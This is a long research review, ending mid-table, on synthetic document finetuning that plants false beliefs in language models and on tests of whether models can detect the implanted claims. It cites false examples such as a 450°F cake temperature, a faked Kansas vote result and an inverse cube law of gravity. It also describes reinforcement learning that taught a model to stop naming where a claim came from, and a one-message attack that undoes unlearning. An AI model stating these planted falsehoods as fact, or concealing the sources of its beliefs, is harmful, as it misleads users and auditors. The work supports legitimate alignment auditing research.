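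A model's stated confidence can be generally reliable without exposing an implanted falsehood. Researchers call a model's confidence calibrated when, for example, about 90% of the statements it gives 90% confidence are true. Calibration is measured across many statements, so if a model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 statements and 900 of them are true, adding one implanted falsehood at the same confidence only lowers the share of true ones from 90% to 89.9%. The model would still pass any test of calibration, even if it couldn't tell that the implanted claim is false. Experimenters therefore have to look at the confidence the model gives to that claim itself.

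### How realistic the training documents look

Models can also rate the documents that carried the claim. Slocum and colleagues showed models 40 of the synthetic documents and asked how likely it was that a language model had written each one. The original model often rated them nearly as artificial as documents that opened with a notice saying they were synthetic, yet it still learned from them. The researchers suggest that the model may not assess how realistic a document is during training, or that it may do so but learn just as much from documents it finds artificial.

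Each trained model rated documents on its own subject as more realistic than the original model had. For some of the more plausible claims, the trained models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. This happened with the false account of the Kansas abortion vote and with the false story that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had won unanimous approval.

One explanation is that the documents now agree with what the model treats as true. The original model would treat baking cakes at 450°F as a glaring error, but a model that has adopted the figure would not. Another is that the model has become familiar with the documents' style after training on 40,000 of them. The training mix included as many web pages, so the amount of exposure alone doesn't explain why the synthetic documents came to look more realistic relative to the web pages. But web pages vary much more and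 may be harder to get used to. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the model documents from the same pipeline about a false claim it has not trained on. These documents would also look more realistic if familiar style were the cause, but not if the cause were agreement with the implanted claim.

Either way, training weakens a clue that might have helped with origin discrimination, because a model has less reason to distrust what it learned from documents that seem less artificial to it. This evidence is indirect, because the models judged documents placed in front of them and did not have to remember their training documents or connect a claim with them.

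The ratings also depend on which model gives them. With each round of critique and revision, the trained models rated the documents slightly more realistic and the original model's ratings stayed about the same, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised documents more synthetic. A more capable model may detect signs of generated text that Llama misses. Whether it would still detect them after training on the documents is an open question.

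### Is it real or fictional?

Universe contexts often contain invented people, companies and products, so an experimenter can test whether a model regards these as real, and then whether the training has also changed its view of things the documents never mentioned.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, do this with an unfinished answer: "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Tavoxidine is a name they made up. They read the probabilities of the two possible next words and, for a named thing e, compute

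p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

This is the same normalization as in the two-option test. The researchers average the result over several wordings and system prompts, then compare real things, such as penicillin, with known fiction, such as the Millennium Falcon, and with made-up names that have no source.

The separation score is the mean p(e) for real things minus the mean for fictional ones. For example, if a model scores three real things at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, and three fictional ones at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, the means are 0.95 and 0.05, so the separation is 0.90. If the real things still average 0.95 after training but the fictional ones rise to 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, the fictional mean is 0.35 and the separation falls to 0.60.

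The score would also fall to 0.60 if the invented things stayed at 0.05 and the real ones dropped to an average of 0.65. In that case the model would rate real things as less plausible than before, whereas in the first example it rates invented things as more plausible, so researchers need to report both means along with the difference. A model with a lower score can still rank every real thing above every invented one, as in the first example, where only the distance between them has shrunk.

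Sutradhar and Roger used this test to compare their prompt-based method with ordinary SDF. They paired each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine and Hogwarts with Eton College, so that a preference for certain topics would not distort the score. The SDF results are averages over 25 versions of the small model Qwen3-8B, each trained on one false claim. Nutter and colleagues trained larger models on documents about an AI system with an unusual behavior, such as promoting itself or writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers. Their scores below are averages over four such behaviors.

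| Model and what researchers implanted | Real vs. invented, before → after | Real vs. known fiction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one false claim (Sutradhar and Roger) | 0.938 → 0.620 | 0.992 → 0.925 |
| Qwen3-14B, an unusual behavior (Nutter and colleagues) | 0.874 → 0.314 | 0.848 → 0.386 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, an unusual behavior (Nutter and colleagues) | 0.780 → 0.226 | 0.865 → 0.503 |

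Nutter and colleagues call this loss reality drift. In the single-claim models, it came entirely from greater credulity about invented things, whose mean score rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The mean for their real counterparts also rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. These models still leaned toward "fictional" for the average invented name, since the mean stayed below 0.5, but Qwen3-14B gave invented names an average of 0.588. In a linear probe on the Qwen3-14B models, the change was mainly lower scores for real things, so a model's answers and activations may not shift in the same way.

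The studies differ most on known fiction. The trained Qwen3-14B models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 53%, up from 1% and 3% in the original model. Sutradhar and Roger's single-claim models averaged only about 6% on similar items. Those models were smaller, and each one's training documents covered a single false claim instead of a whole pattern of AI behavior. The studies also used different lists of names, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

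The test also allows a direct comparison between implanted things and genuine ones. After training, Qwen3-14B gave the invented things in its documents an average p(e) of 0.951, up from 0.251. Adding the published separation of 0.314 to the made-up average of 0.588 gives an average of 0.902 for real things. So the model was at least as confident about things that exist only in its training documents as it was about things like penicillin. The implanted things may have scored slightly higher because some of the real names are probably obscure, or because of how often the documents repeated the invented ones. The model still gave unrelated made-up names a far lower average.

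### Whether the drift comes with the belief

If accepting one invented thing inevitably made a model accept others, reality drift would simply be part of believing the implanted claim. Nutter and colleagues have evidence against this. Their alternative method, called grafting, trains on the same documents but starts from the pretrained model, before the later stages of training that turn it into a chat assistant. It then adds the resulting change in the weights to the finished assistant:

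grafted model = θ_post + Δ.

Here θ_post stands for the assistant's weights and Δ for the change the pretrained model learned from the documents. For Qwen3-14B, grafted models accepted the implanted things slightly more than models trained in the usual way (0.981 against 0.951), but kept a larger separation between real and made-up things (0.697 against 0.314). Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern.

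The researchers suspect that ordinary SDF disrupts what the assistant learned in its later training. At least at first, the grafted Llama models showed the intended behavior much less often, so some of grafting's benefit might reflect a weaker change overall. That can't explain all of it, because the belief in the implanted things was just as strong. In a further experiment with five false claims in Qwen3-14B, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things, though it implanted the claims somewhat less strongly (82 versus 93 on a 100-point scale).

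The masked tag from the common set-up also helps. When Nutter and colleagues put one in front of every document, the average p(e) that Qwen3-14B gave to made-up things after ordinary SDF dropped from 0.588 to 0.277, and for known fiction from 0.517 to 0.257. The original model's separation of 0.874 means that its average for made-up things was at most 0.126, so the tagged models' average was still at least twice as high. The tagged models also showed the intended behavior less. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained with the tag may have drifted less than those in the table, but we can't safely assume that they didn't drift at all.

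Drift makes high plausibility ratings harder to interpret. If a trained model gives the Fibonacci claim about financial markets an 8, it may have adopted that claim in particular, or it may now give higher ratings to any confident statement about an unfamiliar discovery. Asking the model to rate an invented discovery from another field before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities. Similarly, the real-or-fictional test can compare the researcher invented for the Fibonacci documents with invented researchers whom no document mentions. The test is less useful for the cake claim, because ovens, cakes and 450°F are all real and only the connection between them is false.

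## Asking a model what it was recently trained to believe

The most direct test of origin discrimination is to ask a model what its recent fine-tuning contained. To show that it recognizes where the 450°F figure came from, the model has to come up with the subject itself, because the question doesn't mention cakes or ovens. Slocum and colleagues tried this on models trained with several versions of their training method. They told each model that its recent fine-tuning had included some false information and asked what that might be. A reply counted if it gave specific information about the implanted subject.

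One of the implanted claims is about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In reality, the drug had a controversial approval and was later recalled. In the false universe context, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration votes 12–0 in its favor after a trial in which it reduced patients' functional decline by 37%. When asked to identify the false information, the trained model replied that this was hard without more details, then listed areas where inaccuracies are common. Under medical research, it mentioned Relyvrio, with its recent committee recommendation and complex trial data, before moving on to computer chips and software.

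The reply counts because it names the right subject, but the model mentioned the drug only as an example of something open to different interpretations. It never called the 12–0 vote false or claimed to remember any documents about it. Because the drug's real approval was controversial, even the original model might name it occasionally.

A list also gives the model several chances to hit the subject. If each item names it with probability q, and the items are roughly independent, a list of n items names it with probability

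1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, a single guess is correct 5% of the time, and a list of ten guesses includes a correct one 40% of the time. A model that writes longer lists will therefore seem better at identifying its training. Asking every model for exactly one guess would avoid this.

Models trained on the synthetic documents alone, without web text or the masked tag, could name some of the implanted subjects but not others.

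### The same question about true information

Slocum and colleagues then changed one word in the prompt, telling the models that the recently added information was *true*, and again asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted subject about as often as before. The researchers conclude that the models named it because training had made it so prominent, rather than because the claim seemed false to them.

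The first part of this conclusion is sound. A model that judged the 450°F figure to be false, and used that judgment to answer, should mention cakes more often when asked for false information than for true. But the control doesn't rule out origin discrimination. A model could recognize the cake documents as recent without knowing they were false, and name them under both wordings because both ask about recent training.

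An invented example shows which further questions could distinguish these explanations. Suppose an experimenter collects 200 replies to each question and counts how many mention the temperature for baking cakes. The last three columns describe models trained on the cake claim that differ in what causes their answers.

| Question | Original model | Salience only | Origin discrimination only | Truth discrimination only |
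|---|---|---|---|---|
| What false information did your recent fine-tuning contain? | 1% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| What true information did your recent fine-tuning contain? | 1% | 28% | 28% | 4% |
| What did you learn early in pretraining? | 1% | 29% | 2% | 3% |
| What is a common false belief? | 1% | 27% | 2% | 31% |

Slocum and colleagues asked the first two questions. Similar rates on both are evidence against the explanation in the last column, but fit the explanations in the two columns before it equally well. The third question would distinguish between those two, because a model influenced only by salience should mention cakes whatever stage of training the question is about.

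Even a clear match between the first two rates doesn't rule out a small effect of falsity, especially on subjects that the model rarely names under either wording. With 200 replies each, the difference between 30% and 28% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in one direction to 11 in the other.

The "origin discrimination only" column also depends on the model accepting the experimenter's statement that the recent information was false. If the model relied on its own judgment, it would consider 450°F correct and might leave it out when asked for false information. It would then mention 450°F *more* often under the "true" wording. That result would be good evidence that the model recognized the claim as recent and still believed it.

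A model may also be able to tell true claims from false ones without doing so here. The model that rejected the inverse cube law was given both accounts of gravity, but an open request to name something false gives a model no second account to compare. The control therefore shows how models answer this one question, but doesn't establish whether they can recognize the claim as false at all.

Slocum and colleagues also found evidence of salience in how models trained only on the synthetic documents answered unrelated questions. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the Relyvrio model used the drug as an example. When asked how to make committee votes moving in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it suggested a character whose sister had died of ALS and who was now reviewing the Relyvrio results. A subject that comes up in advice to novelists will probably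 come up in a list of possible errors too, so salience could explain the mentions without any memory of training. Testing whether it explains all of them would require comparing mention rates on questions that differ only in whether they ask about recent training.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six successive stages whose activations reflected the order in which it had learned things, and reports that models can access this information directly. If so, a model could in principle tell recent claims from older ones. An open-ended question about false information may test this ability poorly, because the model must recall the right claim before it can consider when it learned it. Questions that name the claims would be an easier test.

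A model can also answer the origin question correctly by reasoning. If it has information about Indonesia's relations with BRICS in January 2025 and knows that its pretraining text ends earlier, it can infer that the information came from later training. A newer model may also have read about these experiments in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues published all 24 claims, so a model that saw their paper might guess that it was trained to believe cakes bake at 450°F whenever someone mentions fine-tuning on false claims. The original model would make the same guess before any fine-tuning, which is one reason to always ask the original model the same question.

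### Why the subject comes up so readily

The training loss explains much of the salience. A model trained on documents has to predict the opening words of each one with almost no context. If nearly every document is about the same subject, the model can lower its loss by making that subject more probable from the start.

Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to "cake" as the first word of a document. The loss on that word is −ln(0.00001), or about 11.5. If training on cake documents raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The model has learned to predict "cake" without any preceding text, and this tendency can carry over to conversations about other subjects.

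Mixing in an equal number of web documents makes that expectation wrong half of the time. If every synthetic document opened with "cake" and no web document did, the best the model could do without further clues would be to give "cake" a probability of about 0.5. The masked tag distinguishes the two kinds of document, so the model can expect cakes only in text that follows the tag. The synthetic documents still contain the claim, so the model learns it either way.

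Slocum and colleagues compared these precautions with several alternatives.

| Change to the training | How often the subject comes up | Acceptance of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount of web text | Less often | Largely kept |
| Web text and masked tag | Still less often, and models almost never identify the claim when asked | Largely kept |
| Masked tag without web text | More often than with both | |
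| Web text and a tag the model also learns to predict | | Weaker, especially in the context comparison |
| 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000 | Much less often | Weaker |
| Invented conversations about the claim, mixed with ordinary ones | Less often | Largely kept |

They also tried penalizing a small Qwen 3 model for departing from the original model's predictions on web text. A very strong penalty reduced salience with little loss of belief, but worked less well than the masked tag.

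These results are better evidence for the salience explanation than the true-versus-false control is. The model with web text and a masked tag still trained on 40,000 documents about one subject and accepts the claim, but it almost stopped identifying the claim and mentioned the subject less often in unrelated conversations. If its answers had come from remembering that training, a short tag in front of each document shouldn't have made much difference.

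Another possibility is that the model can identify its recent training only when the tag is present, since that is when it has learned to bring up cakes. An experimenter could test this by putting the tag in front of the origin question and, separately, in front of an unrelated question. If the model named cakes only in reply to the origin question, it would have kept some memory of where the claim came from. If it named cakes in reply to both, the tag would only have made the subject salient again.

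Even with these precautions, the final models mention the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model does, and an auditor who can collect many replies might detect even a small difference. For example, if the original model names the subject in 1% of replies and the trained model in 3%, an auditor would need about 760 replies from each to detect the difference in four out of five attempts. An auditor who doesn't know the subject in advance would need more, because some of the many other subjects would also differ in frequency by chance.

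### Questioning over four turns

A single question often failed to reveal the implanted claim, so Slocum and colleagues had a second language model question the trained one over four turns. They told the questioner to help the trained model work out what the implanted claim might be, but didn't tell it the subject. This accurately identified some claims that a single question had missed.

Part of the improvement could come from having more attempts. If a single reply names the subject 15% of the time, at least one of four independent replies will name it about 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴). But the replies in a conversation aren't independent, and a questioner can use each one to choose the next question. If the model mentions medical research, the questioner can ask about drugs, and then about drugs for neurological diseases. Each step brings the conversation closer to the implanted subject,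 where a salient claim is more likely to come up.

The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model accessed a memory of its training. The model could instead have followed increasingly relevant prompts. Asking the original question four times in separate conversations would show how much extra attempts contribute. Giving the original model the same interview would show how often the questioner reaches the subject by chance.

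The difference between memory and salience matters less to an auditor trying to find out what someone implanted. Suppose the auditor has only one trained model but can interview it 100 times. If 30 of the conversations end on Relyvrio and no other subject comes up more than three times, the drug is an obvious lead, whatever caused the model to mention it. An audit may therefore not need the controls that a scientific claim about self-knowledge requires.

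### Asking about surprising beliefs

Slocum and colleagues also found that models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, even though this question doesn't mention training.

A model that calls its own belief unconventional may have picked up that description from its training documents. This is a simpler explanation than truth discrimination, in which the model would have detected that most people disagree with the belief. Words that express surprise appear much more often in the training documents than in ordinary web text. The language model that wrote the documents may have recognized that the claims were unusual, and it presented them as unexpected discoveries. Even the universe contexts contain this kind of language, and the one for the Fibonacci claim describes it as one of the most fascinating discoveries in behavioral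 economics.

Training on documents that describe a claim with words like "surprising" links the claim to those words. A question that uses the same words then makes the model more likely to answer with the claim, even if it treats the claim as true. Similarly, a baker who has read many articles about "the surprising truth about oven temperatures" may well think of 450°F when asked for a surprising fact, even if he is sure the figure is correct.

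Slocum and colleagues think the language of surprise in the documents likely drives the effect. Training one model on the original documents and another on copies without that language would test this explanation. If the second model didn't name the claim, the wording would be responsible. If it still named the claim, it might be comparing the claim with its other knowledge. In that case, the question should work better for egregious claims than for false accounts of events after the knowledge cutoff, because nothing the model learned in pretraining makes those accounts surprising.

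Auditing teams can also use the question as a shortcut. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build test models to check for such shortcuts beforehand, and to make sure the model that writes the documents doesn't describe the claims as surprising.

### When the claim is in the prompt

Models do much better at naming a source when the claim is in their prompt. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether their answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. If the document stated that the capital of France was Tokyo, the model should answer "Tokyo" and credit the document. If the document stated an irrelevant fact about snow, it should answer "Paris" and credit its own knowledge. Both the answer and the reported source were as expected in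 92% to 100% of runs, except that one model's rate was 81% to 82% when the document was irrelevant, mainly because it refused to answer.

The researchers then investigated how the models did this, using only the runs with the expected results. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Deleting the stored results for the document after the model had answered never changed the source it reported. Replacing the results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same words but a different source, always switched the report to the other run's source. The model was therefore relying on information it stored while producing the answer. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that models report their sources accurately in general, and the task was simple. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*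 (2026) also found near-perfect source attribution within a conversation when models made single judgments, but a different pattern after a delay.

An implanted claim leaves no comparable trace because the conversation contains no document. Whether the model answers 350°F or 450°F, the figure comes from its weights. If someone asked the model trained on the cake claim to choose between "document" and "own knowledge", the right answer would be "own knowledge" for both figures. Success on this task therefore doesn't show that a model can tell claims it learned in fine-tuning from those it learned in pretraining.

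Sutradhar and Roger tried to make models treat claims in the prompt as their own knowledge. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, puts each training document's claim inside a special tag in the system prompt and computes the loss on the document alone. They included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, to limit other changes. They then put new false claims in the tag and tested the model in ordinary conversations.

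A reply counted toward the belief rate if it acted on the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it named the tag or prompt as the source. In one example, a tag in the prompt stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that it *remembered* this founding date, and it calculated an age of 28.

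In the main tests, the original Qwen3-8B almost always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a tagged claim. Its belief rate on simple questions about the claims was 0.09, which rose to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The appendix gives about 0.54 for 100 claims, so the size of the first increase is uncertain, but the rate rises with the number of claims in both sets of results. The rate was lower for false claims from two public datasets, rising from about 0.16 after training on 100 claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

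A higher belief rate can mean that the model accepts more claims, names their source less often, or both. We can separate these effects using a smaller experiment, in which Sutradhar and Roger trained models on 40 false claims, varied the number of documents per claim, and tested the models on 80 new claims.

| Documents per claim | Replies that act on the claim | Replies that also don't name the prompt | Share of acting replies that name the prompt |
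|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.08 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the other two; for the original model, it is (0.30 − 0.08) / 0.30, or 73%. With 100 documents per claim, the model acted on claims nearly twice as often as the original. The share of those replies that left out the source also nearly doubled, from 27% to 50%, so the two changes contributed about equally to the higher belief rate.

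A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently. It learned to follow the tag but usually still said where the claim came from. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but the rate of doing so without naming the prompt stayed at or below 20%. The smaller model named the prompt more often for events after its knowledge cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger argue that it attributes these events to the prompt because it has no prior knowledge of them.

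To reduce these mentions further, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for acting on the claim without naming the tag or system prompt. This raised the belief rate but made it a less trustworthy measure of belief because, as they caution, the model could have learned not to mention the source without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model fully satisfied the measure, with a belief rate of 1.0, while writing almost no reasoning.

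Partly because of this problem, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at the model's activations for signs that it regarded the claims as false. But those readings bear on truth discrimination, and a model could accept a claim as true and still recognize that it came from the prompt. It would be useful to also ask the direct question that Afendulev and colleagues used. If a model no longer volunteers the source but still identifies it when asked, training has changed what it mentions more than what it can recognize. The experimenter would have to leave this question out of the reinforcement learning, or the model could learn to give the wanted answer to it too.

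## Warning the model that something false was implanted

When asked an open question about its recent training, a model has to identify the implanted subject unaided. A warning followed by a specific question makes the task easier. The experimenter tells the model that some of what it learned may be false, then asks how hot an oven should be for a cake. The question names the subject, so the model only has to decide whether to trust the implanted figure of 450°F. If it now answers 350°F, it had kept the correct figure but didn't give it without the warning.

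Either ability could lead the model to drop the figure. Truth discrimination would be enough by itself. A model with only origin discrimination could recognize that the figure is recent and combine that with the warning that something recent was false. A warned model that still answers 450°F therefore lacks both abilities or isn't using them.

### Three levels of warning

Slocum and colleagues tested three warnings, each of which added to the one before:

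1. The model should scrutinize its knowledge before answering.
2. Some of its recent answers supported a false belief.
3. Its fine-tuning taught it to believe something false, so it should cross-examine even what it deeply believes.

The first warning had almost no effect on the models trained with SDF, and the fuller warnings slightly lowered their acceptance of the implanted claims. Models that had the claim only in their prompt dropped it far more often, even after the first warning. Putting the warning in the user's message instead of the system prompt made it slightly more effective, mostly for the prompted models.

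The warning in the main experiments said that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false, and told it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught" and to rely on common sense and first principles. Across the 24 claims, the SDF models again gave nearly as many implanted answers as without the warning, although the warning reduced implanted answers more for some egregious claims. The output of a linear probe on the models' activations also shifted more for prompted models than for SDF models.

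A prompted model has an advantage here because the false claim is in its prompt, while the true answer is still in its unchanged weights. It can discount the text containing the claim, and in Sutradhar and Roger's tests the original model usually named that text as its source. An SDF model has no such text to discount, because the false and true figures, if it still has both, are in its weights.

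The wording of the warning may matter too. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, the replication that used the honey claim, reports that Wang and colleagues had already tried telling models that they were fine-tuned on something false. Their prompted models mostly kept to the claim. Slocum and colleagues' warning also asks what the model "actually" believes, which gives a prompted model a more direct reason to ignore its prompt.

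The scoring could hide an increase in hedging after the warning, because Slocum and colleagues discard replies that the judging model finds ambiguous. Suppose a model gives 90 implanted answers and 10 true ones without a warning. With the warning, it gives 45 implanted answers, 5 true ones and 50 that are too hedged to classify. The score would be 90% both times, because the 50 hedged replies are not counted. Reporting the share of ambiguous replies would show whether this happens.

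Hedging matters most for events after the knowledge cutoff. A model that distrusts what it learned about Indonesia and BRICS has no earlier knowledge of the event, so it can at best say that it doesn't know. That reply would show some ability to tell the implanted claim from genuine knowledge, but it wouldn't lower the score.

### Two answers about the Kansas vote

Slocum and colleagues gave the main warning to models with the false account of the August 2022 abortion vote in Kansas and asked each whether the amendment had passed. In the replies they print, the SDF model said that, "according to verified information", it had passed by 52% to 48% and had immediately triggered a six-week abortion ban. The model given the same account in its prompt answered from its "general knowledge" that voters had defeated the amendment.

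The prompted model could have reached the right outcome without remembering the vote. An amendment either passes or fails, so a model that treats its prompt as false can reverse the stated outcome. But the reply also gave the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", which the false account changes to "Value the Unborn". Reversing the outcome can't produce the real name, so the model must have drawn on its pretraining. The SDF model kept the invented name.

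The same check works for other claims. If a warned model says only that 450°F is wrong, it may just be suspicious of whatever the experimenter asks about. If it gives 350°F, room-temperature butter and a teaspoon or two of vanilla, it has recovered details that the training documents contradicted.

A third model, which Slocum and colleagues had changed by mechanistic editing, also gave the true result and wrote that it wasn't bound by any fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the model could tell the implanted claim from its genuine knowledge, because the editing often failed to implant a coherent version of the claim.

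### Asking the model to find the falsehood

A warning leaves the model to decide whether the current question involves the false information. The critique test removes this uncertainty. Slocum and colleagues first ask an open question to get a reply that asserts the implanted claim. They then ask the model to identify what is false in that reply and answer the original question again. The score depends on whether the final answer fits the implanted account or the true one.

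The warning substantially lowered acceptance of egregious claims. Acceptance of more plausible claims changed much less, and the SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood in them.

The Kansas model failed in this way. Slocum and colleagues told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the passage. It objected to the statement about the six-week ban, contradicted that objection, and then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the outcome itself as the false belief and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, a figure that isn't in the false account.

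The SDF model followed the instruction to find an error but objected to a minor detail instead of the implanted claim. If every objection counted as a detection, this reply would have counted too, so it is better to count only replies in which the model names the implanted claim and changes its answer.

The critique test also pushes models toward rejection, because the prompt asserts that the passage contains a falsehood. A cooperative model may reject a true statement if there is nothing better to reject. To measure this, the experimenter can ask for critiques of true passages with the same wording and compute

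discrimination = rejection rate for implanted claims − rejection rate for genuine knowledge.

A model might reject the implanted inverse cube law in 80% of critiques. If it also rejects true laws of physics in 70% of critiques, the difference is only 10 points, and most of its rejections come from being asked for a critique. If it rejects true laws in 5% of critiques, the difference is 75 points, which suggests that it can recognize either that the law is false or that it was implanted. Adding implanted true claims would help separate these two abilities, since a model that relies on origin alone would reject those as well.

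Slocum and colleagues told the model either that it had written the passage itself or that another model had. Attributing the passage to another model moderately improved the model's ability to spot the falsehood in some cases, possibly because chat models tend to defend their earlier output. The effect fits the earlier finding that a model rarely changes its answer once it has started reasoning from one. When the passage is attributed to another model, the model can reject it without reversing its own position, but it gets no new information about baking or Kansas, so any improvement must come from knowledge it already had.

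### Using a law and rejecting it

The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity uses it to solve physics problems, but identifies it as false when asked to critique a text that asserts it. Wang and colleagues had found a similar split with the context comparison, but there the model was given both the true account and the false one. In the critique test, it is given only the false account, so the objection has to come from its own knowledge. This makes the gravity case some of the best evidence that a warning or a request can get a model to distinguish true claims from false ones when it doesn't do so unprompted.

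Physics offers many ways to make that objection. For a planet in a circular orbit at distance r from the Sun, the length of the year is proportional to r^1.5 under an inverse square law and to r² under an inverse cube law. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 1.88 Earth years (1.524^1.5) under the true law and about 2.32 (1.524²) under the false one. It actually lasts 1.88. A model that remembers the length of a Martian year can detect the error even if the training documents changed its answers about Newton. It may also just remember the correct formula, and the experiment doesn't show which it used.

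The Kansas vote can't be checked this way, because a model can't derive the result from other facts about Kansas. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the related point that whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it.

There are two possible explanations for why the gravity model doesn't apply the same check when it solves a problem. The first is that an exercise requires only a number, not a judgment about whether the formula is correct, and the quickest way to get the number is to use the formula that 40,000 documents have made most likely. In that case, the model has both laws available and the task determines which one it uses. The second is that the model treats the exercise as belonging to the world of its training documents, much as a reader can answer questions about a novel. An experimenter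 could test these explanations by adding that a real engineer will use the answer to launch a satellite. A model that treats the problem as fiction should then switch to the true law, whereas one that just uses the most likely formula may not.

Another result suggests that stating an egregious claim openly can weaken a model's belief in it. When Slocum and colleagues added the false claim to the system prompt of models already trained on it, acceptance of egregious claims fell significantly, even though the prompt was a second source for the claim. Seeing the claim spelled out may have had some of the same effect as being asked to critique it.

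This split makes unlearning vulnerable to an attacker who sends one extra message. After getting instructions from the model, the attacker could claim that another model wrote them and ask what is wrong with them. The results for plausible claims suggest that this would often fail if the false instructions were technical and hard to check, but would be more likely to work if they broke basic rules of chemistry.

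### Knowing about the method

A model may also learn about SDF in general, without being warned that SDF was used on it. Slocum and colleagues simulated this with Wang and colleagues' blog post on the method, after removing its references to the claims that Slocum and colleagues were testing. They trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before implanting the claims, to imitate a future model that had read about SDF in pretraining. They also put the post in the system prompt of models that already had the claims. Neither approach reduced the models' acceptance of the claims.

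To spot the effects of SDF, a model must know that the method exists, suspect that someone has used it on the model itself, work out which of its beliefs are affected, and let that suspicion change its answer. The post describes the method but doesn't tell the model that it has been a subject, so the model must come to suspect this on its own. Combining the post with the strongest warning would give the model both pieces of information and show whether it can use a detailed description of the method to find the implanted claim.

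Removing the specific claims was necessary for a fair test of general knowledge, but it may make the test easier for SDF than real use, because a future model may have read the published list of implanted claims.

Slocum and colleagues also opened each synthetic training document with a notice that it was false and, in one version, listed which parts were untrue. These disclaimers weakened only the egregious claims, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked to judge them.

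### What a pretending model can show

Slocum and colleagues conclude from these tests that SDF produces beliefs that persist when the model reflects on them. But this persistence is informative only if the same warning would have revealed that a model knew the claim was false. The pretending model tests this, because it has been told in its instructions which claim is false.

The pretending model's score dropped sharply under scrutiny in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues but stayed nearly perfect in the replication. This conflict matters because the SDF models' persistence is evidence of belief only if a pretending model would persist less often. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model that believes the claim keeps to it after a warning in 90% of cases and a pretending model does so in 30%. Persistence is then 3 times as likely from a believer as from a pretender, so someone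 who began with even odds should favor belief by 3 to 1. If the pretending model instead keeps to the claim in 100% of cases, as it roughly did in the replication, persistence is only 0.9 times as likely from a believer and is no evidence of belief.

Even the more favorable result has a limit. A warning to the pretending model conflicts with an instruction in the same prompt, and the model can follow only one of them. An SDF model has no instruction to pretend that the warning could override. If the documents had taught it to play a part at all times, it might continue after a warning because it had no visible reason to stop.

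Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this possibility. They trained models on invented conversations with a system prompt that identified the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. The models stopped giving the implanted answers once that prompt was removed. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the models play a role, but not how they ordinarily answer. SDF models give the implanted answers without any such prompt, so they haven't simply learned the same kind of role. When Slocum and colleagues put the instruction to pretend at the top of documents instead of conversations, it fully prevented implanting only for egregious claims.

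A closer comparison would use a model trained to pretend, answering 450°F in ordinary conversation but 350°F whenever a secret password comes before the question. A correct answer after the password would show that the model still had the true figure. The experimenter could then give the three warnings without the password. If the model still answered 450°F, the warnings would have failed to reveal knowledge that a fine-tuned model has. The persistence of SDF models under the same warnings would then be weak evidence that they had lost their knowledge of the true figure.

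## Whether models can report other things they learned in fine-tuning

Warnings rarely made SDF models give up a plausible implanted claim, and models trained with web text and a masked tag almost never named the claim when asked about their training. Research on trained behaviors suggests that language models can report some effects of fine-tuning, so a general inability to do so probably doesn't explain these results. For example, a model fine-tuned to choose risky gambles will often call itself risk-seeking, even though none of its training examples described it that way.

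A report like "I take risks" describes only what the model does, so it doesn't show origin discrimination, even though the model learned the behavior in fine-tuning. A model that had taken risks since pretraining could truthfully say the same thing. The cake model could likewise report that it recommends 450°F without indicating where it got the figure.

### Describing a trained behavior

Betley and colleagues began this line of research in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

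| What the model learned to do | Model | One of the questions afterward | Replies that fit the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a gamble on a large reward to a smaller, certain one | Gemma 2 9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write code with security holes | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
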